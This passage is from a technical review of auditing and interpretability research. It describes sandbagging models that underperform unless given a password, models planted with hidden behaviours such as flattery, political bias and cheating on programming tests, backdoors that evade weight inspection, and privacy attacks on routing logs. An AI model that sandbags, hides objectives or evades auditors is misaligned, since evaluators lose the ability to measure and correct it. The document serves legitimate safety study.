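Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless its prompt contained a password, and Oak did the same only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag but were confusing: Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

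A team of three or four auditors had all the weights, a trusted small model for comparison and 160 person-hours, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each honest model and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, both of which misled them. Their probes, trained on honest and dishonest role-play, were more accurate and gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tests. Later analysis showed that these scores were lower when Cedar received its password. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, so the auditors gave them little weight. Cedar's makers followed rules that forbade training it to evade probes, but a real adversary might train a model to do so.

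In a second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They trained each model except Yew on one correct solution to a test question and looked for a jump in its score. Cedar's performance recovered fully, and they identified it. They also cleared Maple but withdrew their correct verdict on Oak, so they finished with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. They ran out of time to train Yew or to try this method on the hacking exercises, where it later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

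Training on one example also raised the science score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points, so a jump in score does not prove sandbagging. That limitation matters less if the aim is to measure what a model can do. One-example training restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, and a developer could use it without deciding which models were dishonest. The method may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons rather than because of a password.

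The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found features related to errors and hedging in Cedar and Oak. But when they ran the same tests on the ordinary model from which both were derived, the most active feature was related to refusing unethical requests, which auditors might have found equally suspicious.

Cedar is in effect a backdoored model whose trigger turns the bad behaviour off. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes detected when backdoored "sleeper agents" switched to their harmful behaviour. These successes make probes a reasonable addition to monitoring, but the results for Oak and Baobab show that probes can miss one model and wrongly flag another.

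### Prompting against internal tools

AuditBench lets researchers compare many tools on the same task. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it or through sample conversations that showed it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right.

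| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion outside the chat format, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
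| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools that read or change activations helped on one type of model, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering reduced performance the most because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

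Results varied widely between models. For one with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but having the model write the user's messages led to 14 successes. The model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

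Some of the gap comes from how the agent used the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have investigated those features. The tests also applied the main reading tools to activations from only 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only in a particular situation, those activations may contain no sign of it.

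AuditBench is good evidence that, for a small agent with limited time, asking better questions is more effective than using current tools to read activations. It's weaker evidence about models that are better at concealment. Within the benchmark, the average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

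### Why auditors need access to the weights

Cedar's answers looked so much like those of a weaker model that the auditors found nothing suspicious in them. The useful evidence came from probes and fine-tuning, which an outside auditor cannot use through an ordinary chat service. Checks by intervention also require access to the weights.

The prompting methods that did best in AuditBench also require an auditor to be able to send raw text without the usual chat format, or write the first words of the model's answer. The black-box access that outside evaluators often get may not include these options.

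As a compromise, a developer could record activations and send them to the auditor, but the choice of layer would then matter. In the test with the hidden objective, natural language autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the reward-model theme. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the theme. An auditor who received activations only from the later layer could have missed the main finding.

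Access to the weights is also not enough, because some planted backdoors provably escape every efficient test of the weights. Plain document search succeeded in the same experiment, which is a strong argument for access to training data as well. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access.

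### Tracing a network that changes its route

Data-dependent routing limits what an attribution graph can show, even with better access to the model. The graph predicts the effect of a small change while holding the complicated parts of the network fixed, including the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Experts that the router doesn't select contribute nothing to the output, so a graph of the selected experts doesn't show what would have happened if the router had selected others.

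The earlier router, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, runs experts 1 and 2. If a feature contributes 0.6 to expert 2's score and −0.6 to expert 3's, removing it changes the scores to 2, 0.4, 0.6 and −1, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. The graph's prediction was based on the feature's effect through experts 1 and 2, but the intervention ran experts 1 and 3. The prediction can therefore be wrong even if the graph described the original computation correctly. A researcher can separate the feature's effect through the original experts from the effect of switching experts by running the intervention twice, once with experts 1 and 2 held fixed and once with the router selecting experts as usual.

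Rarely used experts are also harder to study. If an expert processes 1% of tokens, a researcher needs 100 times as much text to collect as many examples as from a layer that processes every token. A probe trained on common routes may be unreliable on a rare one because the vectors it reads come from different weights. Looped models pose a similar problem because the same layer may use a feature differently on its first and fourth passes. The graph then needs a separate entry for each pass.

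An auditor may not be able to reproduce the computation under investigation. When the choice of experts depends on other requests in the batch, running a suspicious prompt alone can select different experts and produce different activations. To reconstruct the original computation, the operator would have to record the experts chosen for every token, which creates the privacy risk described earlier.

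## Networks designed to be easier to inspect

Researchers can restrict a network before or during training so that an auditor can follow some part of it directly. They have done this with the weights, the values from which the network computes its answer, and the router that chooses its experts. A readable part is useful to an auditor only if it helps to produce the output.

### Weight-sparse transformers

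In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) has a connection to every number in the token's vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed nearly all of these connections. The researchers, from OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They began with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are non-zero, and tightened the limit gradually. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. (People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but nearly all the weights inside each expert are non-zero.)

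The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. For each one, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with every other node fixed at its average value. Nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to the token's vector. The surviving nodes and the non-zero weights between them form a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

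The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing quote the model writes.

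An auditor can test such an explanation by using it to predict a mistake. A second circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. The average shrinks as the text grows, so Gao and colleagues expected a very long nested list to make the model close too few brackets. Both the pruned circuit and the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something the model computes.

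Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing quotes uses only nine of them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can also produce a simple circuit that misrepresents the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "she"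 or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still scored 81%, but many of the pruned circuits almost always predicted the wrong pronoun. An auditor reading one of those circuits would wrongly conclude that the full model relies on this shortcut.

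Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training itself. The experiments set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting their circuits badly damaged task performance, but they also say the circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

The non-zero weights perform the model's actual computation however well the pruning works, but most of them still lack an explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. The rules were reliable on new text for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Even a correct rule describes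 only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

A related design restricts activations instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block to be active for any token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model was 86.6% accurate at predicting whether the neuron was active, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model of equal quality and 50% for guessing.

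Because this model's units are known, it can also be used to test tools for interpreting trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared its directions with those of the real neurons. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest autoencoder direction was only 0.465. It was 0.709 for a transcoder, which is trained to approximate the block's output from its input, as the replacement features in attribution graphs are.

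### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts scores for concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) credits the design to Koh and colleagues (2020). Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers.

Suppose a model scores a photograph of a mole from 0 to 1 for an irregular border (b), uneven colour (u) and large size (d), and then computes

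s = 2b + 1.5u + d − 2.2,

probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, s is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. A doctor who sees that the border is regular can change b to 0.1, which lowers the probability to 25%. The auditor can check each concept against the photograph and knows exactly how each one affects the answer.

However, the exact scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names. Suppose doctors tended to put a ruler beside suspicious moles, so a ruler predicted malignancy in the training data. The network could learn to score an irregular border as 0.6 without a ruler and 0.95 with one. Both scores count as "irregular", but the higher one raises s from −0.1 to 0.6 and the probability from 48% to 65%. An auditor who looks only at which concepts are present would not see that the ruler changed the diagnosis.

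Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would block this leak but also discard useful differences, such as how irregular the border is. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strict bottleneck can also lose accuracy because the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Some designs therefore add an unnamed channel for the remaining information and train it to contain as little as possible about the named concepts, but the answer then depends partly on unlabelled numbers.

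### Named concepts in language models

Covering general text requires a very long list of concepts. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core of language models, citing 2025 work by Sun and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, did this in 2026 with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They used automatic tools to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merge them into more than 33,000 concepts, and label over a trillion tokens of text.

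Steerling's concept layer sits just before the step that scores each possible token. The model computes each score by adding contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts of the vector, so removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. But the concept layer has only 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest belong to an ordinary transformer, and the list of concepts doesn't explain how its hidden vectors determine which concepts are active.

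*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes how an auditor could respond to a harmful answer from the model. The auditor identifies the concepts and training documents behind the answer, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. In one example, a prompt led the model to write instructions for explosive devices.

A commenter on the forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The exact sum of concept contributions partly addresses this objection, since a concept with a large contribution does affect the output. But the concept's name may still not describe what the number represents.

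### Readable routing

In an ordinary router, an expert with a long row of weights can get a high score even if that row points in a rather different direction from the token's vector h. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, a study first released in 2025, remove the effect of length by using

r_i = τ cos(h, a_i),

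where a_i is a learned vector for expert i, called its semantic anchor, and τ is a learned scale.

For example, let h be (3, 4) and let the rows for two experts be (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with h are 6 and 4, so an ordinary router chooses expert 1. Their cosines with h are 0.6 and 0.8, so a cosine router chooses expert 2. An auditor can use the cosines to see which tokens lie closest in direction to each expert's row and how far apart the experts' scores were. The gain is modest, because anyone with the weights can compute an ordinary router's scores too.

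Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the two routers in matched models with 256 experts in each of four layers. The experts specialised to a similar degree under both, and the researchers concluded that the training recipe mattered more than the router. They classified 44% to 54% of the specialisation as grammatical rather than semantic, so the name "semantic anchor" somewhat overstates the role of meaning.

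*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) represents each expert by a set of directions and adds a setting that controls how strongly the router favours the best match. An operator can adjust it after training. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the values learned for individual experts correlated with the kinds of language they handled.

Both designs show how a token reaches an expert, but not what the expert does with it. Experts may also not be the natural units to explain. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues studied individual neurons in six models with ordinary routers. They ranked the neurons by how much they contributed on text from each domain, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while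 samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons for one domain were spread across experts that also contained neurons for other domains.

Experts are still informative, since for a typical domain, 13% to 23% of them held 66% to 83% of the neurons that ranked highly only for that domain. But a record of which experts ran can't show which of their neurons contributed to the output. The ranking of neurons also kept changing during pretraining after the ranking of experts had largely settled, so an auditor who tracked only experts could miss a change in what the model does.

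### What readability costs

Weight-sparse training needs by far the most additional computation. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from doing this efficiently. On NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, the units for dense matrix multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

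Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues report that this was still difficult in late 2026.

One way to avoid this training is to start with a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices,

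W ≈ AB.

Researchers converted a trained GPT-2 Small into a sparse model by replacing all 48 of its attention and feed-forward matrices. After brief fine-tuning, the converted model predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting the dense model's original training. Both models were only about 68% sparse, much denser than OpenAI's sparsest models. On two of four tasks, deleting circuits from the model trained to be sparse had little effect, which suggests that it did not depend on those circuits.

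| Design | Source | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights from the start | Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model of similar ability |
| Sparse factors of a finished model | Yan and colleagues | All of GPT-2 Small, and one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B | Little extra training, but the result is an approximation |
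| Sparse activations | Korznikov and colleagues | Five layers | Blocks about 2.3 times as wide to go from 64 active neurons to 8 at equal quality |
| Named concepts | Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Average benchmark results within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |
| Cosine routing | Ternovtsii and Bilak | 295 million parameters | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 1% higher under one training schedule and 0.4% lower under another |

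The benchmark comparison for named concepts doesn't show how much the concept layer itself affects performance, because the other models had more training. In smaller matched experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Their measures of readability improved as models grew, the opposite of the difficulty with sparse weights. But these measures assess how well the model predicts and uses labelled concepts, not how much of its internal computation a person can follow.

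### Attacks that remain possible

None of these designs prevents someone from planting a backdoor. An attacker can poison a weight-sparse model's training data, and a network with few weights can still contain a cryptographic check. Fewer connections would make the backdoor easier to trace once an auditor had a triggered input. Without such an input, the auditor has no task to prune the model for and must inspect the connections directly. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that direct inspection could work for the quote circuit but think it would be difficult for the bracket-counting circuit.

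Inspecting a sparse copy of a finished model can miss a rare behaviour in the original. Yan and colleagues normally fit the copy to activations from ordinary text, so the copy may lose that behaviour. They also offer a version that uses only the weights and gives all directions equal importance. This version might preserve more of a backdoor, but at high sparsity it predicts ordinary text less well.

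In a concept bottleneck, a backdoor could act through an unnamed channel or through small shifts in the named scores. If someone has already used the trigger, tracing the output to training documents might lead an investigator to the poisoned examples. But the controls that let an operator suppress harmful concepts also let anyone who downloads the weights strengthen those concepts.

Sparse activations could weaken the sponge attack described earlier. If at most 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active, a sponge example can't add many non-zero activations in those blocks, and the time saved by skipping zeros should vary less between inputs. Readable routing doesn't stop an attacker from sending many tokens to the same experts, and an attacker who has the weights can use the anchors to work out which hidden vectors to aim for.

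Making a network easier to read can also expose more of a user's text, since concept scores describe the text's subject in plain words. Even coarse routing records carry some information about the subject. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with many of one domain's neurons received a share of that domain's traffic 3.65 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of traffic from other domains. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from expert choices alone, and an operator who wants to explain those choices has a reason to also log the similarity to every anchor.

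Each similarity gives one linear equation for the direction of the token's hidden vector. Ternovtsii and Bilak's models have 256 experts per layer and vectors of 512 numbers, so one layer's log supplies about half the equations needed to calculate that direction. An attacker with the weights could instead try each possible next token and compare its similarities with the log, much as SipIt does with complete vectors. The log would therefore need the same protection as the prompts.
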